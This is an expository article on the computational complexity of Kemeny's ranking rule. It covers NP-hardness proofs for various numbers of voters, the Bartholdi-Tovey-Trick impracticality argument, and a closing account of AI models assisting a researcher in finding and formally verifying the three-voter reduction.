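Borda's method has no such guarantee. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) uses a profile with three ballots abcd, two bcda and two cdab. Borda's count gives c 13 points, b 12, a 11 and d 6, so the ranking is cbad. If d, in last place, withdraws, a gets 8 points, b 7 and c 6, which reverses the order of the other three. The Kemeny ranking is abcd with d and abc without it.

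Lederer's main result covers bivariate scoring rules, which include both Kemeny's rule and Borda's. Such a rule gives a consensus ranking points for each pair of items that it orders as a voter does, and subtracts points for each pair that it orders the other way. The number of points depends on the two items' positions on that voter's ballot. Kemeny's rule uses one point for every pair, while Borda's uses the difference between the two positions.

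Lederer proves that these are the only rules that satisfy consistency and the condition on blocks, along with four standard requirements: equal treatment of voters, neutrality, continuity, and returning the ballot itself when there is only one voter. Of these rules, only Kemeny's also satisfies the condition that the ranking of any set of items depends only on how the voters order the items in that set. This condition is compatible with Arrow's theorem because it doesn't require the ranking of a and c alone to match their order in the ranking of a, b and c.

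### Too coarse when ballots have ties

Another objection is that a Kemeny ranking with ties can lose an order that the ballots determine, as with the examiners' pass-or-fail ballots. Mirkin and Fenner adapted their check for this effect from a test that I. Muchnik proposed in 1969 for methods that combine classifications. The test breaks a classification into two-way splits, one for each category, and checks whether the method can recover the original classification from them. A method that minimises the corresponding distance for unordered categories merges any classification with more than four categories into a single class.

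For rankings, suppose the true order of seven items is abcdefg, and each of six ballots cuts it in a different place, with ties on both sides of the cut. In Kemeny-Snell units, the scores are:

| Consensus | Score |
|---|---|
| abcdefg, no ties | 70 |
| ab, then cde, then fg | 52 |
| abc, then defg | 44 |

If two items are k places apart, k ballots separate them and 6 − k tie them, so ranking one above the other adds less to the sum of distances than tying them only when they are more than three places apart.

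The full order isn't the mean ranking either, because its sum of squared distances is 854, compared with 416 for the two-group ranking. As in the examiners' case, requiring a consensus without ties restores the full order.

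## The proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that finding the consensus is NP-hard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won the election* that finding the ranking closest to the ballots, as Kemeny's rule requires, is NP-hard. Their proof translates any directed graph into a set of ballots whose closest ranking gives the graph's smallest feedback arc set. Since finding that set is NP-hard, finding the closest ranking is too.

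### The yes-or-no version

The decision version of Kemeny's problem is to determine, given a profile of linear orders and a number b, whether some ranking has a Kemeny score of at most b. Scores here are in swap units.

This problem is in NP, with the ranking as the certificate. To check it, we count the pairs on which it differs from each ballot and compare the total with b. For 100 voters and 20 items, that takes 100 × 190 = 19,000 comparisons.

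Anyone who could answer the yes-or-no question quickly could also find the optimal score by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores. With ten voters and four items, the score must lie between 0 and 60, so six questions are enough.

### Two voters for each arc

To prove hardness, we start with a directed graph that has N vertices and A arcs, and look for ballots whose majorities match the arcs. One voter can't represent one arc, because a ballot ranks every pair of items. In 1953 David McGarvey found a way round this with two voters whose other preferences cancel. For an arc from u to v:

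- The first voter ranks u, then v, then all the other items in any order.
- The second voter ranks those other items in the reverse order, then u, then v.

Both voters put u above v. They disagree on every other pair, because the first puts u and v above everything else, the second puts them below everything else, and the two list the remaining items in opposite orders. Together they add 2 to the margin of u over v and leave every other margin unchanged.

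Repeating this for every arc gives 2A voters. McGarvey was interested in voting paradoxes, not computation.

For example, the graph with arcs a→b, b→c, c→a, c→d and d→a needs ten voters. The last column gives the distance from each ballot to the ranking bcda.

| Arc | First voter | Second voter | Distances to bcda |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | abcd | dcab | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| b→c | bcad | dabc | 1 + 4 = 5 |
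| c→a | cabd | dbca | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| c→d | cdab | bacd | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| d→a | dabc | cbda | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The vote is 6 to 4 in the direction of each arc. No arc joins b and d, and on that pair the voters split 5 to 5.

### Why the score counts arcs

We can write any ranking from left to right, draw the graph's arcs on it, and then work out the ranking's total distance from the two voters for an arc u→v.

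There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of items. The two voters disagree on every pair except u and v, so the ranking contradicts exactly one of them on each of those pairs. Those pairs add N(N − 1)/2 − 1, whatever the ranking is. The voters agree on u and v, so the ranking contradicts neither of them if the arc points right and both if it points left. In the table, four arcs point right in bcda, and the two voters for each arc together contribute 5. The arc a→b points left, and its two voters together contribute 7.

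Adding up over all A arcs gives

Kemeny score = A·N(N − 1)/2 − A + 2 × (number of arcs pointing left).

Only the last term depends on the ranking. The reduction therefore turns the question "does this graph have a feedback arc set of at most k arcs?" into the question "does some ranking of these ballots have a score of at most b?", where

b = A·N(N − 1)/2 − A + 2k.

It remains to show that the two questions always have the same answer.

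Suppose first that the graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arcs. We can then order the vertices so that only arcs in this set point left. The score of this order is at most b by the formula.

Now suppose some ranking has a score of at most b. By the formula, at most k arcs point left, and the arcs that point left always form a feedback arc set.

The translation is also fast. It produces 2A ballots of N items each, and A is at most N(N − 1) if no arcs are repeated. A graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 arcs becomes 2,000 ballots, or 200,000 entries. We can write the ballots and calculate b without knowing anything about the graph's cycles.

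### The ten voters' consensus

In the example, N is 4 and A is 5, so the fixed part of the score is 5 × 6 − 5 = 25. A ranking would score 25 only if every arc pointed right, which is impossible because the graph has two cycles, a→b→c→a and a→b→c→d→a. The next possible score is 27, with one arc pointing left.

Both cycles pass through a→b and b→c, so removing either arc breaks both. The remaining arcs force the order bcda if a→b is removed and cdab if b→c is removed. No other arc belongs to both cycles, so these are the only two Kemeny rankings, each with a score of 27. The reduction gives b = 25 for k = 0, where the answer is "no", and b = 27 for k = 1, where it is "yes".

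Alphabetical order, abcd, scores 29 because c→a and d→a point left. These two arcs also form a feedback arc set, and putting either back restores a cycle. But another feedback arc set has only one arc. It is easy to check that a feedback arc set has no superfluous arcs, but hard to find the smallest set.

### Arcs in both directions

A directed graph can contain both u→v and v→u. The preferences of the four voters for these arcs cancel on every pair, including u and v, so neither arc appears in the majority graph.

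The proof still works when the graph contains both u→v and v→u, because it counts arcs of the original graph rather than majorities. In any ranking, exactly one of these two arcs points left, and the formula includes it. The smallest feedback arc set must also contain one of them, since u→v→u is a cycle.

Suppose we add b→a to the example. There are now 12 voters, who split 6 to 6 on a and b, and the fixed part of the score is 6 × 6 − 6 = 30. The ranking bcda overrides no majority, but a→b still points left, so its score is 32.

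Peters instead presents the reduction through the majority margins, giving every arc a weight of 2. This version needs a graph without opposite arcs, which we can obtain by deleting both arcs of each opposite pair and lowering k by one for each pair. In either version, we must also delete every arc from a vertex to itself and lower k by one for each, because such an arc belongs to every feedback arc set and no ballot can represent it.

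### The authors' own ballots and units

Peters credits the reduction from feedback arc set to the 1989 paper, but that reduction may not have used McGarvey's pairs of voters. The paper's bibliography does not list McGarvey. It does list a 1959 article by Richard Stearns, *The Voting Problem*, which also deals with producing given majorities from ballots.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick published their own construction in the same journal that year, in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989). They needed ballots that produce any pattern of wins and ties, with every win by exactly two votes. Their method starts from a perfectly balanced electorate and then adjusts it.

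If the number of items N is odd, all the pairs can be divided among (N − 1)/2 closed tours, each of which visits every item once. A tour gives 2N ballots, one for each starting point and direction. The reverse of every ballot is also in the profile, so every pair is tied. Any two items u and v are adjacent on one of the tours, so some ballot ends with v, u. Swapping them on that ballot makes u beat v by two votes and doesn't affect any other pair.

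With three items there is one tour, and its six ballots are the six possible rankings. To produce the cycle a→b→c→a, we swap the bottom two items of cba, acb and bac, which become cab, abc and bca. This gives two copies each of abc, bca and cab, the same six ballots that McGarvey's method produces.

For an even number of items, Bartholdi and colleagues add a dummy item and delete it from the ballots at the end. The four-item graph then needs 20 voters instead of ten, and the optimal score is 57 instead of 27, but the Kemeny rankings are still bcda and cdab. Their lemma gives the number of voters as N(N − 1), which is 12 for four items, not 20. The lemma is still correct, because adding two voters with opposite ballots to McGarvey's ten gives 12. The hardness proof needs only a polynomial number of voters, and both constructions meet that requirement.

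The threshold b also depends on the unit. In *An Operations Research Look at Voting*, Trick (2009) measures a ranking by the margins it overrides, so reversing a majority of three votes adds 3 to the total. In *Metric and latticial medians*, Monjardet, Barthélemy and colleagues (2009) count ordered pairs, which gives the Kemeny-Snell distance.

| Unit | Threshold for k arcs | Optimal score of the ten voters |
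|---|---|---|
| Overridden margins | 2k | 2 |
| Swap distance | A·N(N − 1)/2 − A + 2k | 27 |
| Kemeny-Snell distance | A·N(N − 1) − 2A + 4k | 54 |

Monjardet and colleagues credit the theorem to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, and also to work by James Orlin in 1981 and Olivier Hudry in 1989.

The translation needs no margin larger than 2, because feedback arc set is already hard when every arc counts equally. This avoids a complication that Monjardet and colleagues discuss for larger margins. Debord's extension of McGarvey's theorem produces arbitrary even margins, but it uses about as many voters as the sum of the margins. A margin of a trillion takes only 13 digits to write down but would require about a trillion ballots, so the translation would be too slow unless we listed each different ballot once with its number of copies.

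### When the consensus may contain ties

The theorem also applies to Kemeny and Snell's original setting, in which rankings may contain ties. All the ballots in the reduction are linear orders, so breaking the ties in an optimal ranking gives an optimal linear order. A fast algorithm for the version with ties would therefore solve the version without them. Monjardet and colleagues also list the version with ties as NP-hard.

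### From the ranking to the winner

Many elections need only a winner, but even finding the winner without ranking everyone cannot be done in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Smith (2011) gives a short argument for this in *Kemeny Condorcet method, NP-complete to determine winner*, a post to an online discussion group.

A Kemeny winner is an item that comes first in at least one Kemeny ranking. Suppose that some fast method always names one. We run it, write down the item it names, delete that item from every ballot, and repeat. After N − 1 rounds one item remains, and we put it last. The items in the order we wrote them down form a Kemeny ranking.

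To see why, let x be the first item named. Some Kemeny ranking starts with x. Reordering the items below x doesn't change how they compare with x, so we can replace their order with any Kemeny ranking of those items without raising the score. The same argument applies in each later round.

In the ten-voter example, b and c are both Kemeny winners. If the method picks b first, the remaining arcs c→a, c→d and d→a form no cycle, so the later rounds give c, d and a, in that order. If it picks c first, the later rounds give d, a and b. These are the two Kemeny rankings found earlier.

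A method that only decides whether a given item is a Kemeny winner would also be enough. In each round, we could test the items one by one until we found a winner, which would take at most N(N − 1)/2 tests over all the rounds, or 190 for 20 items. This is a looser kind of reduction than the one from feedback arc set, because it uses the method many times instead of translating one instance into one other. The consequence is the same, since a polynomial number of fast steps is still fast overall.

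### Lewis Carroll's voting rule

Kemeny's rule was a secondary subject of the 1989 paper, whose abstract is about a rule that the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed in 1876. Trick suggests that Dodgson may have designed the rule to win a vote about a belfry in Oxford.

Carroll's rule elects the item that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent items on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. In the nine-voter example, four ballots are abc, three are bca and two are cab. Item a beats b but loses to c by 5 to 4, so swapping c and a on one bca ballot makes a the Condorcet winner. Item b needs two swaps to overtake a, and c needs three to overtake b, so Carroll's rule elects a.

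Kemeny's rule counts the same kind of swap but has a more demanding goal, which is to make all the ballots identical. That takes ten swaps in this profile. Carroll's rule is easy to apply here because each item loses to only one other. An item that loses to several rivals may overtake two or three of them on one ballot and only one on another, so we have to choose which ballots to change, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

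Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given candidate has won under Carroll's rule. *Voting and social choice*, a summary of this research from Georgia Tech, where all three worked, calls it a "delicious paradox" that a candidate's term could expire before anyone knew they had won. Trick recalled 20 years later that treating a voting rule as an algorithm with a running time was a new idea at the time of the proof.

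### The impracticality argument

A society troubled by the hardness of Carroll's rule could simply choose another rule. Bartholdi and colleagues therefore proposed a broader kind of result, which they called an "impracticality theorem". It says that *every* fair voting rule takes too long to compute on some elections. For Kemeny's rule, the argument has four premises:

1. A fair rule for producing rankings is neutral, consistent and has the Condorcet property.
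2. Kemeny's rule is the only rule with all three properties.
3. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard to compute.
4. If a rule is NP-hard to compute, it is impractical, at least in the worst case.

The second premise is Young and Levenglick's theorem, and the third is the result proved above. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. A rule does satisfy the conditions here, but nobody can compute it quickly on every profile unless P equals NP.

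Trick states the theorem for consistent rules, meaning rules under which two groups that choose the same candidate also choose that candidate when they vote together. No rule that elects Condorcet winners has this property when there are three or more candidates, so the theorem, taken literally, applies to no rule. The argument works with Young and Levenglick's definition of consistency, in which the two groups have to agree on a whole ranking. It also needs their version of the Condorcet property, which covers adjacent candidates throughout the ranking and not just the winner.

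### Giving up one of the three properties

Critics are most likely to reject the first premise. Giving up any one of its three conditions makes a fast rule possible.

Without the Condorcet property, a committee can use Borda's count, which takes time proportional to the number of voters times the number of candidates.

If consistency is not required, some fast rules always elect a Condorcet winner, and Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick recommend one of them in their companion paper. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by the number of pairwise contests won minus the number lost. Their version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the candidates that each tied candidate defeated, and chess federations use similar tie-breaks. The rule is neutral and fast, but they prove that working out how to manipulate it is NP-complete. They want voting methods that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", and call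 this one reasonable. It can't be consistent about winners, since it elects Condorcet winners. So Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who made the impracticality argument, did not regard consistency as essential to a reasonable rule.

Dropping neutrality also allows a polynomial-time method, although neutrality seems the hardest condition to object to. Suppose a committee goes through the pairs in alphabetical order and follows the majority on each, unless its earlier decisions already force the opposite order. It leaves tied pairs open and returns every ranking that fits its decisions. This takes polynomial time because each step only requires checking for a cycle.

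The alphabetical rule satisfies the other two conditions. It amounts to comparing rankings by how many voters they contradict on the first pair, using the second pair only to break ties, then the third, and so on. When two groups combine, their counts for each pair add up, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the count for only that pair. The proofs that Kemeny's rule is consistent and has the Condorcet property therefore also apply to this rule.

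The result can be unattractive, though. For the nine voters, the committee first puts a above b and then c above a, which forces c above b, against a majority of 7 to 2. The resulting ranking, cab, has a Kemeny score of 14, compared with 10 for abc. If the items had different names, a different majority might be overruled.

If the committee instead takes the pairs in order of margin, largest first, it is using Nicolaus Tideman's ranked-pairs rule. That rule depends on the votes rather than the alphabet, but it isn't consistent.

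### Asking for less than a ranking

The first premise also assumes that the outcome has to be a full ranking. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, shows that if the ballots are linear orders but the outcome only has to separate one winner from all the rest, who are tied with each other, then minimising disagreement gives Borda's winner, which is easy to compute.

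We can check this on the five experts, three of whom submit abc and two bca. In Kemeny-Snell units, the total distances are:

| Outcome | Distance to each abc | Distance to each bca | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, b and c tied | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| b first, a and c tied | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| c first, a and b tied | 5 | 3 | 21 |

The best outcome puts b first, as Borda's count does, although a majority prefers a to b. Every outcome of this form has the same number of tied pairs, and each tied pair adds 1 to the total distance for every ballot. The totals therefore differ only in how many voters put each rival above the winner, which is what Borda's count measures.

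This differs from asking who comes first in a Kemeny ranking, which remains hard in general. A committee that needs only one winner can thus keep Kemeny and Snell's distance and have a fast rule, but it loses the guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected.

### Does NP-hard mean impractical?

The fourth premise is also open to objection, because NP-hardness concerns the slowest inputs. Bartholdi and colleagues discuss this limitation in connection with manipulation. They concede that real elections may be small, or that people's preferences may have a structure that makes them easy to handle, and call these empirical questions. They reply that the classical theorems on manipulation are also worst-case results, since they prove that manipulable elections exist without establishing how many there are.

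That reply is less convincing for the impracticality argument. One manipulable profile refutes the claim that a rule can never be manipulated, but a rule that is slow on one profile can still be practical for a committee whose votes never produce that profile.

In one respect, slow profiles matter more for finding a winner than for manipulation. Trick expects rules of thumb to be useful to manipulators but not, in many applications, to the people who count the votes. A manipulator gains whenever the rule of thumb works, but an election official who finds a nearly optimal ranking may still announce the wrong winner. In the example with nine voters, bca has the second-lowest score, 12 compared with 10 for the consensus, but puts b first instead of a.

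A polynomial-time algorithm isn't necessarily practical either. Trick gives the example of an American election in which the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of voters. With 150 million voters and a billion steps per second, the count would take about 100 million years.

Trick also draws a conclusion that the theorem doesn't support. In the slides, Trick writes of a method that takes about N! steps, "No use trying to reduce the n!" If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out every polynomial running time, but it doesn't rule out running times between a polynomial and N!, such as 2ᴺ. For 20 items, 2ᴺ is only about a million, while N! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

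## How few voters make the problem hard

The proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick uses two voters for every arc of a graph, so larger graphs need more voters. The proof doesn't settle whether the problem is hard for a fixed number of voters, such as three judges or four search engines. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) wanted to merge the results of search engines, where a few voters rank many pages.

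With one voter, the consensus is that voter's ballot. With two voters, either ballot is a Kemeny ranking. If the ballots are A and B, the total distance of any ranking S is d(A,S) + d(S,B), which is at least d(A,B) by the triangle inequality. Ballot A has a total of exactly d(A,B), because its distance from itself is 0, and the same holds for B. A program can therefore return the first ballot without reading the second. The argument also covers ballots with ties, because the Kemeny-Snell distance still satisfies the triangle inequality.

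### Two opposite ballots change nothing

Suppose two voters whose ballots are the reverse of each other join a profile. Any ranking orders each pair of items differently from exactly one of them, so together they add m(m − 1)/2 to the score of every ranking of m items. The Kemeny rankings therefore stay the same.

A fast method for five voters would therefore also work for three. We could add two opposite ballots to the three, run the method, and get a Kemeny ranking of the original profile. In general, if the problem is hard for n voters, it is hard for n + 2. The converse doesn't follow, because most profiles contain no opposite ballots to remove.

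This leaves finding the smallest even and smallest odd numbers of voters for which the problem is hard. Hardness for three voters would imply hardness for six, since casting each ballot twice doubles every score, but hardness for four needs its own proof.

### Four voters

Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four voters. Like the 1989 proof, theirs starts from the feedback arc set problem, but it first splits every arc by putting a new vertex in the middle. An arc from a to b becomes two arcs, one from a to x and one from x to b. The size of the smallest feedback arc set doesn't change, because removing either half of a split arc breaks the same cycles as removing the original arc.

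For example, take the triangle with arcs a→b, b→c and c→a, and call the midpoints x, y and z in that order. The split graph is the six-arc cycle a→x→b→y→c→z→a. Four ballots produce it:

| Voter | Ballot | How the voter lists the items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | axbycz | Each vertex, then the midpoints of its outgoing arcs |
| 2 | czbyax | The same groups in reverse order |
| 3 | zaxbyc | The midpoints of each vertex's incoming arcs, then the vertex |
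| 4 | ycxbza | The same groups in reverse order |

Voters 1 and 2 agree only that a is above x, b above y, and c above z. Voters 3 and 4 agree only that x is above b, y above c, and z above a. Each of these six pairs therefore has a 3 to 1 majority, and the other nine split 2 to 2. The tied pairs add 18 to every score. Following all six majorities would add 6, but they form a cycle, so every ranking must go against at least one, which adds 2 more. The optimal score is therefore 26, which the first voter's ballot achieves.

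Four voters are enough for a graph of any size. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters*, explain this with stars. A star is one item with arcs to several others, or with arcs from several others. Two voters can produce any collection of stars that share no items, with a margin of 2 on each arc and a tie on every other pair. In a split graph, every midpoint has one arc coming in and one going out. The arcs into the midpoints therefore form one collection of separate stars and the arcs out of them form another, and each collection takes two voters.

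The proof in the online proceedings has two errors. The printed ballots of voters 3 and 4 put each vertex before the midpoints of its incoming arcs, but the text describes the opposite order. With the printed ballots, every majority would favour an original vertex over a midpoint, and no cycle could arise. The threshold also omits pairs consisting of a vertex and the midpoint of an arc that doesn't touch it, so for the triangle it would be 20 instead of 26. Both errors are easy to fix. Bachmeier and colleagues credit *On the complexity of crossings in permutations* (Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng, 2009) with correcting a small error in the reduction.

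With pairs of opposite ballots, the result extends to every even number from four up.

### Why odd numbers are harder

The four-voter proof relies on ties. A fifth voter would break all nine ties in the example, and the new majorities could favour a different ranking. With an odd number of voters and linear ballots, the majority graph is always a tournament.

If the number of voters is odd but unlimited, a proof can get around this by taking many copies of each of the four ballots and adding one voter. That voter can change the difference between two rankings' scores by at most the number of pairs of candidates, so with enough copies the extra ballot can only break ties among the Kemeny rankings of the original four. This doesn't work when the odd number of voters is fixed. A proof must then show that feedback arc set is hard on tournaments and that a few voters can produce the hard tournaments.

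Dwork and colleagues pointed out that the three-voter problem reduces to feedback arc set on tournaments, whose difficulty was also unknown in 2001. But this reduction could not prove the three-voter problem hard, since three-voter profiles could still have been an easy special case.

Three voters can produce only a tiny fraction of the tournaments on 50 items, because there are about 10¹⁹³ ways to choose three ballots but about 10³⁶⁹ tournaments. Bachmeier and colleagues checked by computer that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven items. On eight items, there are 6,880 tournaments if those that differ only in the items' names count as one, and three voters cannot produce 96 of them. Five voters can produce every tournament on up to ten items.

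### Blocks of similar items

Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that feedback arc set is NP-hard on tournaments. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman gave a randomized reduction in 2005, and Noga Alon removed the randomness in a proof published in 2006. *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005), which also appeared at a conference in 2006, gives a more direct proof. All the later proofs for odd numbers of voters use the main idea of Conitzer's proof.

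Conitzer calls a set of items similar if every item outside the set either beats all of them or loses to all of them. At least one ranking that overrides the fewest majorities keeps such a set in one block. To see why, suppose a ranking splits the set into two parts with other items between them. If at least half of the items in between beat the members of the set, we can move all the items in between above the upper part without overriding more majorities. Otherwise, we can move them all below the lower part. Repeating this joins the whole set into one block.

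Replacing some items with blocks of M copies each makes some majorities count more than others, even in a tournament where every margin is 1. Putting two blocks in the wrong order overrides M² majorities, putting a single item on the wrong side of a block overrides M, and putting two single items in the wrong order overrides one. If M is large enough, an optimal ranking must first minimize disagreements between blocks, then those between blocks and single items, and finally those between single items.

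Conitzer reduces from maximum satisfiability. An instance is a list of clauses such as "v or not w", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least a given number of them. Each variable v gets six blocks, three of which form a cycle. Two blocks in the cycle stand for "v is true" and "v is false", and whichever comes first sets the variable's value. The third block can also come first, but this never helps. Each clause is a single item, and if the chosen values satisfy the clause, its item can be placed where it overrides M fewer majorities. We can therefore use the optimal ranking to determine how many clauses an assignment can satisfy.

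### Seven voters

Conitzer's tournaments can be large, and the proof sets no limit on the number of voters needed to produce them. *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (Peters, 2016) gives ballots for seven voters that produce slightly modified versions of these tournaments. The full proof is in the paper by Bachmeier, Peters and others.

The first voter ranks the variables' blocks in a fixed order, followed by the clauses. This ballot alone would give every pair a margin of 1, but some majorities would go the wrong way. One arc in each variable's cycle needs to be reversed, and each clause has to beat three of every variable's six blocks, but the first voter ranks it below all six.

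Three pairs of voters make the corrections. Each pair adds 2 to chosen margins and cancels out on all the others, so a chosen margin of −1 becomes 1. The first pair makes every clause beat blocks 1, 2 and 3 of every variable v, which is right if v doesn't appear in the clause. A clause that contains v should instead beat blocks 1, 3 and 4, and a clause that contains "not v" should beat blocks 1, 2 and 5. The other two pairs make these changes and repair the cycles.

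Two pairs of voters are enough for this only because the proof restricts the formulas. Each variable occurs once in a clause of length three, once in a clause of length two, and once negated in another clause of length two. The remaining corrections then form separate stars, as in the four-voter proof. Satisfiability is still NP-complete for such formulas.

The result covered all odd numbers of voters from seven up, but left three and five open. Conitzer's tournaments couldn't settle the case of three, because three voters' rankings cannot produce some of them.

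### Three voters and the maximum cut

In July 2026 Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard for three voters. The reduction is from maximum cut, an NP-complete problem about graphs whose connections, called edges, have no direction. We divide the vertices into two sides, L and R, and say that an edge is cut if it has one end on each side. Given a graph and a number k, the question is whether some division cuts at least k edges. In a triangle the maximum is two, because two of the three vertices must be on the same side.

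The reduction turns each vertex into a gadget, a group of items built to have exactly two optimal orders, one for each side. This gadget has six items and the ballots AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. The ballots split 2 to 1 on every pair. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C.

| Order | Majorities overridden | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | D over A, E over B, F over C | 15 + 3 = 18 |
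| DAEBFC | B over D, C over D, C over E | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Each of the three ballots | | 20 |
| Any order other than the first two | At least four | At least 19 |

Both optimal orders are six swaps from each ballot, while the ballots are ten swaps from each other. So with three voters, unlike with two, sometimes no ballot is optimal.

To see that there are only two optimal orders, consider two collections of cycles:

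- D→A→B→D, E→B→C→E and F→C→D→F
- D→A→C→D, E→B→D→E and F→C→E→F

No two cycles in the same collection share an arc, and every ranking must override at least one arc of each cycle, so every ranking overrides at least three majorities. If it overrides exactly three, each of them must belong to a cycle in each collection. Only six arcs do: D→A, C→D, F→C, C→E, E→B and B→D. In this order, each arc shares a cycle with the next, and the last shares one with the first. Three arcs that cover all six cycles must therefore be every other arc on the list. There are two ways to choose them, and each determines one of the two orders.

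### The three ballots

Suppose the graph has n vertices, numbered 1 to n. Each vertex gets its own copy of the gadget, with every letter replaced by a block of M = 1000(n + 1)⁴ items. Voters 1 and 3 list the gadgets from 1 to n, and voter 2 lists them from n to 1, so a majority puts each gadget above those with higher numbers. Within each gadget, the voters order the blocks as in the six-letter ballots. Voter 3 reverses the items inside each block, so those pairs also split 2 to 1.

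For each edge between vertices i and j, where i < j, Peters adds two single items, ℓ and r. Let q be the number halfway between i and j. Voter 1 inserts ℓ and r into gadget i, voter 2 into gadget q, and voter 3 into gadget j. The table shows where each voter puts ℓ and r relative to every gadget, and which blocks beat them by majority.

| Gadget | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Blocks that beat ℓ | Blocks that beat r |
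|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before i | Below | Above | Below | All | All |
| i | AℓEFBrCD | Above | Below | A | A, B, E, F |
| Between i and q | Above | Above | Below | None | None |
| q | Above | BDF, then ℓ and r, then ACE | Below | B, D, F | B, D, F |
| Between q and j | Above | Below | Below | All | All |
| j | Above | Below | CDrEABℓF | A, B, C, D, E | C, D |
| After j | Above | Below | Above | None | None |

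At gadgets i, q and j, two voters cancel each other out, so the third decides the majorities. At every other gadget, two voters agree and outvote the third.

For the proof to work, the halfway number q must be a whole number, and i and j must be at least 6 apart. Peters ensures both by renumbering vertex 1 as 6, vertex 2 as 12, and so on, and filling the gaps with vertices that have no edges. This doesn't change which edges can be cut.

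The voters also have to split 2 to 1 on every pair of single items. If the two items belong to the same edge, voters 1 and 3 disagree. Suppose instead that all three voters put an item of one edge above an item of another. Voters 1 and 3 place these items by the smaller and larger ends of their edges, so neither end of the first edge has a higher number than the matching end of the second. Because the edges are different, at least one end has a lower number, so the first edge also has the lower halfway point. But voter 2 lists the gadgets backwards and therefore ranks the two items the other way, which contradicts the assumption.

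Every pair of items in the profile therefore has a margin of 1, so a ranking's score is again the number of pairs plus the number of majorities it overrides.

### Why a cut edge saves M

A mistake between two blocks adds M² to the score, so an optimal ranking lists the gadgets from 1 to n and arranges each gadget's blocks in the order ABCDEF or DAEBFC. The first order puts the vertex on side L, and the second puts it on side R. Only ℓ and r are left to place.

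Moving ℓ down such a ranking lowers the score before gadget i, where every block beats ℓ, and raises it between i and q, where ℓ beats every block. It lowers the score again between q and j, and raises it after j. The best position is therefore inside gadget i or gadget j. It can't be inside gadget q, because ℓ would have to pass at least two whole gadgets that it beats, adding 12M to the score, and could lower the score by at most 6M within q. The same applies to r.

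Because q is halfway between i and j, the two gadgets are equally good apart from what happens inside them. If d is the difference between i and j, ℓ overrides (3d + 2)M majorities outside its own gadget in either position, and r overrides (3d − 1)M.

The vertex's side matters inside the gadget. Suppose ℓ goes into gadget i, where A beats ℓ and ℓ beats the other five blocks. If the order is ABCDEF, we can put ℓ directly after A without overriding any majority. If the order is DAEBFC, D is above A, so ℓ must go either above A, which beats it, or below D, which it beats. Either choice adds at least M. Gadget j gives the same result, with F in A's role. For r, the sides are reversed, and the least it can add is M in a gadget on side R and 2M in one on side L.

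Since each item can go to either end of the edge, it goes to the better one:

| Ends of the edge | Added by ℓ | Added by r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on side L | 0 | 2M | 2M |
| One on each side | 0 | M | M |
| Both on side R | M | M | 2M |

A cut edge therefore saves M. One item per edge wouldn't be enough, because ℓ alone is in its best position whenever at least one end of the edge is on side L, so putting every vertex on that side would satisfy all the edges at once.

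If the best division cuts c edges, the smallest possible number of overridden majorities is

3nM² + (sum of (6d + 3)M over all edges) − cM,

plus at most n⁴ for pairs of single items. Since n⁴ is less than M, those pairs can never outweigh one more cut edge. The graph has a division that cuts at least k edges exactly when some ranking overrides no more majorities than this formula gives with k in place of c, plus n⁴.

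### How the reduction was found

Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a five-voter reduction in a single attempt, after working autonomously for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Ultra is a mode in which the model can use many subagents. The prompt included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, along with a warning not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, an approach that earlier attempts had taken and that Peters considers a dead end.

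This reduction was complicated, with a 26-item gadget and further gadgets as "walls" to keep the ranking in order. Peters had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it, then asked Claude to work towards three voters. Claude made little progress but left notes and scripts. Using these notes and the five-voter reduction, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a three-voter reduction in roughly four hours.

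Peters describes the simplification that followed as the main human mathematical contribution. Peters suggested, among other changes, requiring edges that are long and have a whole-number halfway point, which allowed a smaller gadget and removed several cases from the proof. A satisfiability solver helped design the six-item gadget. Peters and Claude models also formalised the proof that the reduction is correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

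The three-voter result also covers five voters, by adding two opposite ballots, so the 26-item gadget is no longer needed.

### Madarasi's proof

Madarasi independently proved the same theorem in a paper that was essentially complete when Peters's appeared. Madarasi's proof also reduces from maximum cut and uses six blocks for each vertex, but it counts the cut edges differently.

Madarasi uses only graphs in which every vertex has exactly four edges. If X is the set of vertices on one side, counting four edges for each vertex in X counts every cut edge once and every edge inside X twice. Therefore

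number of cut edges = 4 × (vertices in X) − 2 × (edges inside X).

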